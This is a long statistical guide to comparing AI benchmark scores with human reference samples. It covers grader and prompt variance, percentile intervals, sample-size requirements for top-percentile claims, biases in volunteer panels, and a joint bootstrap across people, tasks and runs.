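| 400 | 1 | 50 | 20,000 | ±5.3 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | ±4.4 points |
| 400 | 5 | 1 | 2,000 | ±4.0 points |
| 400 | 10 | 1 | 4,000 | ±3.7 points |

For the cost of the original five runs, the evaluator could run five differently worded prompts once each and cut the interval by a quarter. (All of these intervals are for the eight existing tasks. A claim about new tasks would add the between-task term of 0.0018, which is larger than all the others together.)

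A small pilot can estimate the components only roughly. In Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated data, four prompt wordings gave a prompt component of 0.053 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which take little effort to write. Repeated runs can also make scores look more reliable than they are. In the same example, five runs with one prompt and one AI grader had an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement, but the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 once other prompts and graders counted as equally acceptable.

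### Where the error lies in real evaluations

Messing applied this kind of analysis to several real evaluations. One used 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three AI graders judged whether each response was safe, eight times with each of five wordings of the grading instructions. The choice of graders accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements between graders about particular responses for another 17%. Repetition contributed less than half a percent. Using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. The full design would require 120 times as many and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

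On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no graders, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. The best use of a budget was therefore to include as many different questions as possible and then add prompts. Repeating each question three times instead made errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

Messing also tested ordinary confidence intervals on 4,676 comparisons of chatbot answers. The target was the average result over all three graders and five prompts. Intervals computed from one grader and one prompt worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time, because the additional data narrowed them around the result of that one setup. The test shows how well an interval accounts for the choice among reasonable graders and prompts, but not whether the graders were right.

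Some published intervals are narrower still, because they reflect only repeated runs of the same items. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on 89 tasks, such intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing also counted variation between tasks and between the software frameworks that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. In the invented study, the run-only interval of 1.1 points would be about a fifth as wide as the 5.4-point interval that includes variation between items and prompts.

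### The limit on what more items can do

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, made the AI system the object of measurement and asked how well graded benchmarks distinguish one system from another. The study had 42 systems, which were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine AI graders scored their answers to items from four sets on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each. (At first, 99.8% of the repeated gradings were identical, because a server was returning stored copies. Anyone who finds almost no variation between runs should check for this.)

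When all systems face the same items and graders, a hard item or a strict grader affects them all and drops out of the comparison. What remains is error that favors particular systems:

error variance = σ²(system × item) / items + σ²(system × grader) / graders + σ²(system × item × grader) / (items × graders) + σ²(run) / (items × graders × runs)

With one grader and an unlimited number of items, every term vanishes except σ²(system × grader), the variance from graders favoring some systems over others. Reliability, the share of variance in the average scores that reflects real differences between systems, therefore has a ceiling:

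highest reliability with one grader = σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × grader))

On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.60 with all nine graders in the pool, including a weak one and an outdated one that Anand had included deliberately. With only the six current models, the ceiling rounded to 0.80 but was just below the conventional threshold of 0.8, and reaching that threshold with 30 items took five graders. On the other three item sets, one current grader could pass 0.8. The algebra implies that a ceiling exists, but its height depends on the items, the graders and the grading procedure.

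Changing the grading procedure can help more than adding graders. On the same questions, using MT-Bench's own instructions and scoring scale, with reference answers for some items, raised the ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80. When graders instead chose the better of two answers, the ceiling was 0.99 in a small test with 11 systems. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, a bias evaluators can balance out by presenting each pair in both orders.

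In a percentile study, grader error matters when it favors the system over the people, or the reverse. Suppose this bias varies between graders with a standard deviation of 3 points. Using one grader then adds an error of plus or minus 5.9 points, whether the suite has 400 items or 40,000. Averaging four graders would halve that error if their biases were independent. Anand found that open-weight graders from different model families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family, so using four versions of one model would help less.

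Human graders face the same limit. In Anand's reanalysis of an older study of text summaries, experts favored particular systems more than AI graders did, relative to the real differences between systems, and crowd workers did so even more. Graders can also be consistent but share a mistake, such as a preference for long answers. On those summaries, adding items and graders raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

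### Typical performance or a single attempt

An evaluator can run a system on the same items as often as the budget allows, because each run starts with no memory of the last. As Wang points out, people cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, so a second attempt would also measure what they had learned from the first. It would also take much more of their time. Human reference samples therefore usually consist of single attempts.

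The invented system's standing of 75% is based on the average of five runs, so it compares the system's typical performance with people's single attempts. On the human bell curve, its worst run alone would put it at about 71% and its best at about 79%. Someone who will use the system once, on one long test, should expect that wider range. The run-to-run error that applies to a single attempt is 0.012. Averaging five runs gives a better estimate of the middle of the range but does not reduce this error.

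On short tests, the choice between a single run and an average over many runs also affects the system's percentile. Suppose people's answers vary from one attempt to the next as much as the system's do. On 400 items, luck barely changes the spread of human scores. On a single task with 10 items, it would raise the standard deviation between people from 0.12 to about 0.14. A system that averaged 0.70 over many runs would then outperform about 71% of people instead of 75%, because some weaker people would have had a lucky attempt. Comparing one run with one human attempt includes luck in both scores, but the result is noisier.

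Reporting the best of several runs can make a comparison with people unfair. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. Comparing the 52.9% with the scores of people who tried once would give the system four extra attempts at each task. The comparison could be reasonable if the people also had five attempts, or if the claim were about a larger system that could recognize which of its attempts had succeeded. In the second case, the evaluator should test the larger system, including the step that selects an answer, and average its score over repeated runs.

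## Placing the system among a finite number of people

Suppose the evaluator had run the invented system often enough to know that its accuracy on the 8 tasks was exactly 0.70. Its percentile would still be uncertain, because the evaluator has compared it with only 200 adults.

Neuropsychologists have the same problem. Brain damage differs from one patient to the next, so they often study a single person and estimate how unusual that person's score is among healthy people, using only a control sample. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, a guide to software for these comparisons, mention samples of fewer than ten. Evaluators can use the same formulas with an AI system in place of the patient, although they usually care about high scores and neuropsychologists about low ones.

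### What to do with ties

Even the phrase "percentile rank" is ambiguous. Crawford, Garthwaite and Slick (2009), in *On percentile norms in neuropsychology*, point out that three definitions are in common use and that test publishers often don't say which one they used. The rank of a score can mean:

- the percentage of people who scored below it
- the percentage who scored below it or tied with it
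- the percentage who scored below it, plus half of those who tied

They warn that the choice of definition can change a score's rank considerably. They mainly want the field to settle on a single definition, but they favor counting half of the ties. A test score is a coarse measure of an ability that varies continuously. On a finer test, most people who tie on this one would get different scores, about half above the tied score and half below.

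Ties hardly matter on the full invented suite, since only one or two of the 200 adults would get exactly 280 of the 400 items right, but on a short test they can matter more than anything else. Suppose the system gets 7 right on a ten-item test, and 117 of the adults score lower, 47 score the same and 36 score higher. The system's standing is 58.5% if none of the ties are counted, 82% if all of them are and about 70% if half are. The last figure is close to the 71% that a smooth bell curve gives for the same scores.

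Averaging a system's scores over runs can hide the problem of ties. An average of 7.1 beats everyone who scored 7, and an average of 6.9 beats none of them, so a trivial difference between runs would move the standing by more than 23 points. The evaluator can avoid this jump by calculating a half-tie standing for each run and then averaging the standings.

Burnell and colleagues define a system's standing by the people it "outperforms", which excludes ties, but they then describe a system above the median as able to "match" at least half the sample, which would include them. The difference would be negligible on a long suite.

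### An interval from counting

Each of the 200 adults either scores below the system or does not. If the evaluator drew them at random, the number below follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 200 tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of the standing is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031

The Wilson interval works for people in the same way as for items. For 150 people out of 200, it runs from about 69% to 80%. It uses only the count, so it requires no assumption about the distribution of human scores. It accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of people, and treats the system's accuracy and the 8 tasks as fixed.

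An interval of this width supports the claim that the system does better than most adults on these tasks. It does not support a distinction between the 72nd percentile and the 78th, so two systems with those standings could easily change places if the evaluator tested another 200 people. (When the same people serve as the reference for both systems, the evaluator can still compare the two accuracies directly.)

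### Claims about the top one percent

A system may outperform everyone in the sample. Its estimated standing is then 100%, which nobody should believe, and the useful number is a lower bound. If the system's true standing is p, the chance that all n randomly drawn people score below it is p multiplied by itself n times. The 95% lower bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

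For 100 people the bound is 97.0%, and for 200 people it is 98.5%. The invented study therefore could not support the claim that the system is above the 99th percentile, even if the system beat all 200 adults. That claim needs at least 299 people. Paradžik gets the same number in a blog post on the reverse problem of how much of a population lies above the smallest value in a sample. The required sample depends much more on the percentile than on the level of confidence. For the 90th percentile, 29 people are enough for 95% confidence and 66 for 99.9%.

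If a few people match or beat the system, the evaluator can still calculate a bound from the binomial distribution:

confidence that the standing exceeds p = 1 − P(k or fewer people at or above the system, if the true share is 1 − p)

Here k is the number of people in the sample who did at least as well as the system. The manual page for the *Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals Explorer* (2025) in JMP, a commercial statistics package, gives a formula of this kind. To be 95% confident that the system is above the 99th percentile, the evaluator needs to test 473 people if one of them matches or beats the system, and 628 if two do. The evaluator has to fix the sample size in advance. If they test 299 people, find one who beats the system and then recruit 174 more, the system has had two chances to pass, so the true confidence is below 95%.

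The figure of 299 is also a bare minimum. A system that truly outperforms 99.5% of people would beat all 299 only about 22% of the time, so most studies of that size would fail to confirm a true claim. For a system that outperforms 99.9% of people, the chance of beating all 299 rises to 74%.

### The best person in the sample

With fewer than 299 people in the sample, outscoring the best of them is not enough to establish at 95% confidence that a system reaches the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their highest profile, the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, with a hypothetical system that exceeds the sample maximum in each.

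The highest human score is a poor benchmark because it tends to rise with the number of people tested, so a laboratory could make its system look better by recruiting fewer people. On the invented bell curve, the best person's expected accuracy is about 0.89 in a sample of 50 and about 0.95 in a sample of 200.

A larger sample of people stabilizes the best score much less than it stabilizes the mean. When the sample grows from 10 people to 1,000, the standard error of the mean falls to a tenth, while the standard deviation of the best score falls only from about 0.59 to 0.35 of the standard deviation between people. Bootstrapping does not help either, because about 63% of the resamples include the best person in the original sample and therefore return the same best score.

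The history of ARC-AGI-3's scoring shows the difficulty. The benchmark compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need, and about ten people tried each environment. The Decoder reported that the original baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, because the designers wanted to exclude top outliers. Dropping the best player still leaves the baseline uncertain, because the second-best of ten people falls between the 55th and 98th percentiles of the population in 95% of random draws.

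ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, later changed the baseline to the median player on each level. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explained that one level had forced players into an early choice that could put the minimum number of actions out of reach. Under the earlier, more demanding baseline, one unlucky choice could dominate a player's score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, also tracks a "best first-run playthrough", which combines the lowest action count achieved by any participant on each level. No single person played that well on every level, so a system could fall short of this standard and still beat each individual.

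Ten people give only a rough estimate of the population median, although a median does not drift upward as the sample grows. An interval with at least 95% confidence of containing the population median has to stretch from the second-best of the ten to the second-worst. ARC-AGI-3's median also covers only people who completed the level. When their number is even, ARC Prize takes the slower of the two middle players. In one public environment, 12 people played and 2 finished, so the baseline on the last level would be the slower of those two. A system that needed fewer actions than that player would have outperformed 11 of the 12 people who tried, but its score would place it only above the median.

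ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model was more efficient than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that the model is more efficient than a typical successful player, but it does not show how the model ranks among everyone who tried.

### An interval from a bell curve

Counting uses only whether each person scored below the system and ignores the size of the gap. If human scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the evaluator can use their mean and standard deviation to get a narrower interval from the same people.

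The simplest version converts the system's score to a number of standard deviations above the human mean and looks up the percentile. Neuropsychologists once did this routinely. As Rittmo and McIntosh explain, the method treats the sample's mean and standard deviation as if they were the population's. Small samples underestimate the standard deviation more often than they overestimate it, so patients tend to look more unusual than they are. Crawford and Howell popularized a better statistic in 1998:

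t = (y − m) / (s × √((n + 1) / n))

Here y is the score of the patient or system, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n people's scores. The square root accounts for the two reasons a new person drawn from the population would differ from m, which are that people vary and that m is only an estimate of the population mean. The estimated standing is the percentage of a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom that lies below the formula's value.

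In the invented study, t is 0.08 / (0.12 × 1.0025), or 0.665, which corresponds to a standing of 74.7%. The correction is negligible with 200 people, but with 10 people and a system two standard deviations above their mean, it lowers the estimate from 97.7% to 95.6%.

The interval around this estimate takes a few more steps. Let μ and σ be the unknown mean and standard deviation of the whole population. The true standing is Φ((y − μ) / σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a bell curve below it. The evaluator only observes (y − m) / s, but multiplying that by √n gives:

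√n × (y − m) / s = (δ + e) / (s / σ), with δ = √n × (y − μ) / σ

The term e is the error of the sample mean, rescaled so that it follows a standard normal distribution. Scholz (2008), in *Applications of the Noncentral t–Distribution*, defines the non-central t distribution as the distribution of exactly this kind of ratio, and calls δ its noncentrality parameter. For a given observed value, the cumulative probability always falls as δ rises, so a computer can search for the two limits:

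1. The lower limit of δ is the value for which the observed ratio would be at the 97.5th percentile of the distribution.
2. The upper limit is the value for which it would be at the 2.5th percentile.
3. Since δ is √n times the quantity inside Φ, each limit for the standing is Φ(δ / √n).

The observed ratio in the invented study is 0.667 × √200, or 9.43, and the search gives limits for δ of about 7.2 and 11.6. Dividing these limits by √200 gives 0.51 and 0.82, so the interval for the standing runs from about 70% to 79%.

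Rittmo and McIntosh print the last step as δ divided by n instead of √n. This appears to be a slip, since it contradicts the derivation and would give the invented system an interval of 51% to 52%, far from its estimated standing. They also subtract the results from one when the score is above the mean, because neuropsychologists want the share of people with more extreme scores. An evaluator who wants the share below the system should skip that subtraction.

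A Bayesian simulation can independently check the interval. It draws a plausible population standard deviation given the data, then a plausible mean, and calculates the system's standing in that population. After 1,000 repetitions, the 25th smallest and 25th largest standings are the limits of the 95% interval. Crawford and Garthwaite (2007) found in *Comparison of a single case to a control or normative sample* that this approach and the non-central t method give equivalent intervals for a single score.

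The table compares counting with the bell-curve method for a system that outperforms 75% of the sample and scores two thirds of a standard deviation above the mean.

| People tested | 95% interval from counting | 95% interval from a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53% to 89% | 57% to 87% |
| 100 | 66% to 82% | 67% to 81% |
| 200 | 69% to 80% | 70% to 79% |
| 800 | 72% to 78% | 72% to 77% |

Assuming that people's scores follow a bell curve makes the estimate of the system's percentile more precise. At the 75th percentile the gain is small, about the same as from testing 50% more people. At the 99th percentile it appears to match testing nearly four times as many people, but the assumption is also hardest to check there.

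### Where the bell curve fails

Suppose the evaluator tests 100 adults and the system's accuracy is 0.98, three standard deviations above their mean. If the system outperforms all 100, counting gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 97.0% on the share of adults it outperforms. The bell-curve method gives 99.5%, but the extra 2.5 points come from an assumption about people the evaluator never tested.

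Suppose that 2% of adults are puzzle enthusiasts who would score above 0.98. The system's true standing is then at most 98%. A random sample of 100 adults has a 13% chance of including no enthusiasts, and the scores in such a sample could look normal. The 99.5% bound would be wrong, but the 97.0% bound would still be correct.

Crawford, Garthwaite and colleagues (2006), in *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies*, simulated control scores that did not follow a bell curve and applied tests that should wrongly find a deficit 5% of the time. When the scores were both heavy-tailed and lopsided, the error rate in small samples reached 14.31% for the simple method and 9.96% for Crawford and Howell's. Heavy tails alone affected Crawford and Howell's method much less. An evaluator placing a system near the top of the scale should worry most about a long tail of very able people.

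An evaluator can check for gross departures from normality by sorting the human scores and plotting them against the values expected from a normal distribution. If the scores are normally distributed, the points should fall near a straight line. Scholz warns that with 8 observations the plot can look strongly curved even when the population is normal. In large samples the middle points stay close to the line, but the points at the ends can still stray from it. A formal test such as Anderson-Darling gives more weight to the tails, but no test can examine scores that are absent from the sample.

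A bell curve also fails near the top of the test, because it has no upper limit and accuracy cannot exceed 1.00. In the invented study a perfect score is more than three standard deviations above the mean, so this hardly matters for a system at 0.70. On an easier suite with a human mean of 0.85 and the same standard deviation, the curve would put about 11% of people above a perfect score. A system that answered every item correctly would then get a standing of 89%, even though nobody could score higher.

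Counting is the better default because it loses little precision near the middle of the scale, and near the top the bell-curve method's narrower interval depends on a shape that the data cannot confirm. The bell-curve method is more useful when an evaluator has only a published mean and standard deviation and so cannot count people.

### Luck in people's own scores

Both methods treat each person's score as an exact measure of ability. On a short test, luck spreads people's scores out, so a system's average over many runs ranks closer to the middle than it would if people's scores were free of luck.

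The size of this shift depends on the reliability of the human scores, here the share of their variance that reflects lasting differences between people. For normal scores the relation is:

apparent distance from the mean = true distance × √reliability

A system that is truly two standard deviations above the mean has more ability than 97.7% of people. With a reliability of 0.7, it appears to be 2 × √0.7, or 1.67, standard deviations above the mean, which puts it ahead of 95.3% of people. A system truly at the 2.3rd percentile would appear at the 4.7th.

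| Reliability of human scores | True standing 75% appears as | True standing 97.7% appears as | True standing 99% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73.9% | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| 0.7 | 71.4% | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| 0.5 | 68.3% | 92.1% | 95.0% |

The shift is a bias, so testing more people does not reduce it. With 2,000 people and a reliability of 0.7, the binomial interval around 95.3% would run from about 94.3% to 96.1% and exclude the true standing of 97.7%. Doubling the test's length with similar items does reduce the shift, raising the reliability from 0.7 to 0.82 and the apparent standing from 95.3% to 96.5%.

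The effect is most serious for claims about the top one percent. A system that is truly better than 99.5% of people has a 22% chance of beating all 299 people in the sample if their scores are free of noise. If the scores have a reliability of 0.7, the chance falls to about 1%, because some able people will score above their true ability by luck. An evaluator needs a long test as well as a large sample to support such a claim.

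To estimate reliability, the evaluator can split the items into two halves, correlate people's scores on them and calculate 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.54 gives a reliability of 0.70. This estimate may be too high because it misses any luck that affects a whole sitting, such as a bad night's sleep. Retesting some of the people on another day, with new items of the same kind, would account for that luck.

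Dividing the apparent distance by the square root of the reliability undoes the shift, but the corrected figure depends on the bell-curve assumption and the reliability estimate. For an apparent standing of 95.3%, a reliability of 0.8 gives a corrected standing of 96.9%, and a reliability of 0.6 gives 98.5%. The evaluator should therefore also report the uncorrected standing, which estimates how often the system's typical score would beat that of a randomly chosen person who takes the test once. A claim about who has more of the underlying ability needs the corrected figure.

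## Who was tested and how hard they tried

The intervals in the previous section assume the evaluator drew people at random from the population the claim is about. Suppose the evaluator had instead tested 2,000 university students, with a mean accuracy of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The invented system, at 0.70, would outperform about 58% of them, with a 95% interval from 56% to 60%. That interval is about a third as wide as the one from 200 adults, which ran from 69% to 80%. The 58% figure is a good estimate for students but 17 points too low for adults. Testing more students would narrow the interval without correcting that error.

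Two very large US surveys went wrong in this way. By May 2021, one overestimated COVID-19 vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points and the other by 14, according to a comparison with official records in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021).

### The reference population

The 17 points arise because the two groups' scores follow different bell curves. The system is two thirds of a standard deviation above the mean for adults with upper secondary education, but only (0.70 − 0.68) / 0.10 = 0.2 standard deviations above the mean for students. The table adds two more invented populations.

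| Reference population | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | System's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 0.60 | 0.13 | 78% |
| Adults with upper secondary education | 0.62 | 0.12 | 75% |
| University students | 0.68 | 0.10 | 58% |
| Expert puzzle solvers | 0.80 | 0.08 | 11% |

A real system's percentile moved almost as much when the comparison group changed. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for US lawyers. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* found that this figure fits a comparison with people who took the exam in February, most of whom had failed it the previous July. The same score was at about the 68th percentile among July test-takers, the 62nd among first-time test-takers, and the 48th among those who passed (or the 45th, in the paper's detailed results). The estimates for the last two groups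 assume that scores follow a bell curve.

A sample's country matters as well as its education level. In the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills (OECD, *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*), average literacy scores ranged from 218 in Chile to 296 in Finland, and the overall standard deviation was 55. If scores in both countries had that spread, a system that scored 260, the OECD average, would outperform about 78% of Chilean adults and 26% of Finnish adults. Burnell and colleagues do not specify which country their representative sample should come from.

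Some published human baselines hardly represent a population. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 13 models that convert text into numbers for search and sorting, and the people ranked fourth. Each task had only one or two human annotators, all men aged 20 to 35 with experience in language technology.

An evaluator who has tested the wrong group could try to adjust the results, but using language models to do so is not yet a substitute for testing the right people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, gave language models a subgroup's success rate on each item and asked them to predict the rate for the full sample. On a public set of reasoning tests, the predictions missed by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. On an international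 school test of mathematics and science, the predictions missed by 12 to 16 points and correlated less closely with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted rates did (0.83).

### Recruitment and weights

After defining the population, the evaluator has to choose between a probability sample and a volunteer panel. For a probability sample, researchers select people at random from a list that covers the population. A volunteer panel consists of people who signed up to take studies for money. A panel is cheaper and faster to use, but its members may differ from everyone else in ways that nobody has recorded.

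Quotas and weights can correct for recorded differences. Quotas set in advance how many people the evaluator recruits from each group. Weights adjust the mix afterwards by counting some people more than others.

For example, suppose 60% of the population are non-graduates, but a sample of 1,000 people contains 200 non-graduates and 800 graduates. Each non-graduate gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 and each graduate a weight of 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. If the system outperforms 85% of the non-graduates and 60% of the graduates, its unweighted standing is 65% and its weighted standing is 75%.

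The correction costs precision, because much of the result now depends on 200 people. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1,000² / 2,000 = 500

The design effect is the actual sample size divided by the effective one, which is 2 here. The interval around 75% is therefore plus or minus 3.8 points instead of 2.7. This formula makes the interval slightly too wide when the groups differ in ability, as they do here, and an exact calculation gives 3.3 points. Quotas for education would have kept the weights close to 1 and avoided most of the loss of precision.

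Neither method corrects for characteristics the evaluator did not measure, such as practice at taking tests. Langer Research (2026) cites eight studies as evidence that statistical adjustments do not consistently make volunteer surveys more accurate.

### Test conditions

Burnell and colleagues want people and the system to work under the same conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much conditions matter for questions about images. People got 66.9% right when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people under the first condition and only 6 under the second. In a separate comparison, human accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower when questions had their original two to five answer options than when they had only two.

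Few benchmark papers give enough detail for readers to judge such effects. Kang and colleagues checked 101 of them and found that 52 reported no human baseline and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them and the test conditions.

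If people taking a reasoning test have 30 seconds per item and the system has no limit, slow but capable people will score too low and the system will rank too high. A generous limit that few people reach avoids most of this problem.

Pay affects how people use their time. A flat fee rewards finishing quickly, while a bonus for correct answers rewards effort but also gives people a reason to cheat.

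The evaluator should set the rules for excluding participants before seeing any scores. Removing people because they scored badly would raise the human average and make the system look worse by comparison. Kang and colleagues, for instance, kept online participants who failed no more than two of eight attention checks.

### What goes wrong in volunteer panels

The table shows how four problems would change the invented system's standing of 75%. The sizes of the first and third come from the studies discussed below, and the other two sizes are illustrative.

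| Problem | Assumed size | Apparent standing | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 18% of people | 80% | Trap questions and very easy items |
| Low effort | Everyone loses 3 points of accuracy | 82% | A bonus for correct answers, offered to a random half |
| Help from AI | 9% of people, who gain 1.5 standard deviations | 70% | Keystroke records and a supervised retest |
| Dropout | The weakest 10% quit | 72% | Early scores of people who quit and people who finish |

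#### Random answers and low effort

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analyzed a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 US volunteers. When asked about things that almost nobody has done, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% gave at least one of four such answers. People who click through a survey this way would probably score near chance on a reasoning test, so almost any system would outperform them.

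Removing these respondents cut the share who answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions from 7% to 1%. Matching people to voter records raised that share to 12%, largely because many genuine respondents did not want to give their names. A commercial screening service flagged nearly half the sample, and it flagged people with a high school education or less 13 percentage points more often than college graduates. Some of those people may have been genuine. If so, the same screening in a capability study would remove weaker participants and make the AI system rank too low against humans.

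Low effort is harder to detect because the answers are not obviously wrong. If people paid a bonus for correct answers score higher than people paid a flat fee, the flat-fee scores understate what people can do. A probability sample should also reduce low effort, since a 2026 study quoted by Langer Research found disengagement "far less prevalent" in probability panels than in volunteer ones.

#### Help from AI

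Estimates of how many participants use AI vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys with written answers in 2025. They found signs of AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific, a research recruitment platform, and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants. About 9% submitted answers they had apparently not written themselves, and this group outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

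Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured AI assistance more directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users to 712,930 Prolific submissions. They found help from ChatGPT in 1.0% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted ones. The 1.0% figure is the best estimate for online research as a whole, but it may be too low for a long reasoning test, because assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies and the histories did not cover other AI services.

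Even if only 1% of participants use AI, they could undermine a claim about the top of the scale. Suppose a system outperforms every unaided person, but 1% of participants use a stronger AI and beat it. The smallest sample that could support a claim about the 99th percentile is 299 people, and the system would have only a 5% chance of outscoring all of them.

Keystroke records show when a participant pasted text, but not when they read an answer in another window and clicked on it. About half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data included choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's own AI detector does not cover. Payment decisions did not identify assisted submissions either, since researchers approved 99.6% of them, including all 60 in which the instructions were known to prohibit AI and a payment decision was on record. A more dependable check is to retest a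 random subset of participants under supervision, with new items of the same kind, and see whether their scores fall.

Some respondents may be AI agents rather than people. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents, found automated agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on nine other platforms. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed tests designed to detect AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Careless people may fail such tests too, so the higher figures may not mean more agents. The Prolific-funded study also found that differences in the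 quality of human answers between types of platform had several times the effect of agents or AI help, so the choice of platform is especially important.

#### Dropout

A difficult test that lasts for hours gives weaker participants more reason to quit. If 20 of the 200 adults quit and the system outperforms 130 of the remaining 180, it appears to outperform 72% of adults. The evaluator can bound the error by assuming first that all 20 would have beaten the system and then that none would have, which gives a range of 65% to 75%. The OECD survey addresses a related problem by including adults in its averages even when a language barrier kept them from taking the test.

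### When nobody can take every test

At one minute per item, the hypothetical suite would take each adult almost seven hours, and ten such suites would take 67 hours. The usual solution is to give different groups of people different items, with some items shared between groups to link their results.

Suppose group A takes tasks 1 to 4, group B takes tasks 5 to 8, and both answer the same 40 additional items. Each group averages 0.63 on its own tasks, but on the shared items group A averages 0.60 and group B averages 0.64. Group B is more able, so tasks 5 to 8 are harder than tasks 1 to 4. If the 0.04 difference carries over to tasks 5 to 8, group A would have averaged about 0.59 on them. Assigning people to the groups at random makes such differences in ability smaller, and the shared items help correct for those that remain by chance.

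Kang and colleagues used an incomplete design, in which each online participant answered 240 of the 960 image questions. They made 96 versions of the session so that every question appeared under every viewing condition. The typical question had six online answers per condition, which works well for estimating average accuracy.

A percentile is harder, because the evaluator has to estimate how widely people's whole-suite scores would have been spread. The spread depends on whether the people who do well on one task also do well on the others. If the standard deviation between people is 0.16 on each of the 8 tasks, and r is the correlation between any two tasks, then:

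standard deviation of the average = 0.16 × √((1 + 7r) / 8)

A correlation of 0.5 between the two tasks gives the familiar 0.12 and a standing of 75%. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.088 and 82%, while 0.8 gives 0.145 and 71%. Shared items cannot show which correlation is right, because estimating it requires people who took both tasks.

The evaluator can preserve some of that information by varying which tasks each person takes together. With 14 versions of the test, each containing four of the eight tasks, every pair of tasks can appear in three versions. If 200 people were split evenly among the versions, about 43 would take any given pair. A correlation of 0.5 between two tasks would have a standard error of about 0.12, compared with 0.05 if all 200 people took both.

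If one group takes the reasoning suite and another takes the memory suite, the data also contain no information about how the two abilities correlate. A system at the 75th percentile in each could outperform anywhere from 50% to 75% of people in both.

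## Combining people, tasks and runs in one interval

So far each source of error in the invented study has had its own interval. A reader of the final report needs a single interval that accounts for people, tasks and runs together. Adding the widths of the separate intervals would make the combined interval too wide, because separate errors are rarely all in the same direction.

### The joint bootstrap

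The most direct method is to extend the bootstrap to the whole study. The results form a table with a row for each of the 200 adults, five more rows for the system's runs, and a column for each of the 400 items. One round of the joint bootstrap has five steps:

1. Draw 200 people from the 200, with replacement.
2. Draw 8 tasks from the 8, with replacement.
3. Within each drawn task, draw 50 items from its 50, with replacement.
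4. Draw 5 of the system's 5 runs, with replacement.
5. Calculate every drawn person's accuracy and the system's accuracy on the drawn items, then the percentage of drawn people who score below the system.

The middle 95% of the standings from 10,000 rounds form the interval.

When people and items are both resampled, the number of times a response counts is the number of times its participant was drawn multiplied by the number of times its item was drawn. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives an example in which a resample contains one participant twice and one item three times, so that participant's answers to that item count six times.

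The steps should match the claim. An evaluator who only wants to describe performance on these eight kinds of task should keep the tasks fixed by skipping step 2. If the claim is about a single attempt by the system, step 4 should draw one run instead of five. If several graders scored everyone's answers, the evaluator can draw graders as well. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to any number of such factors by drawing each one independently.

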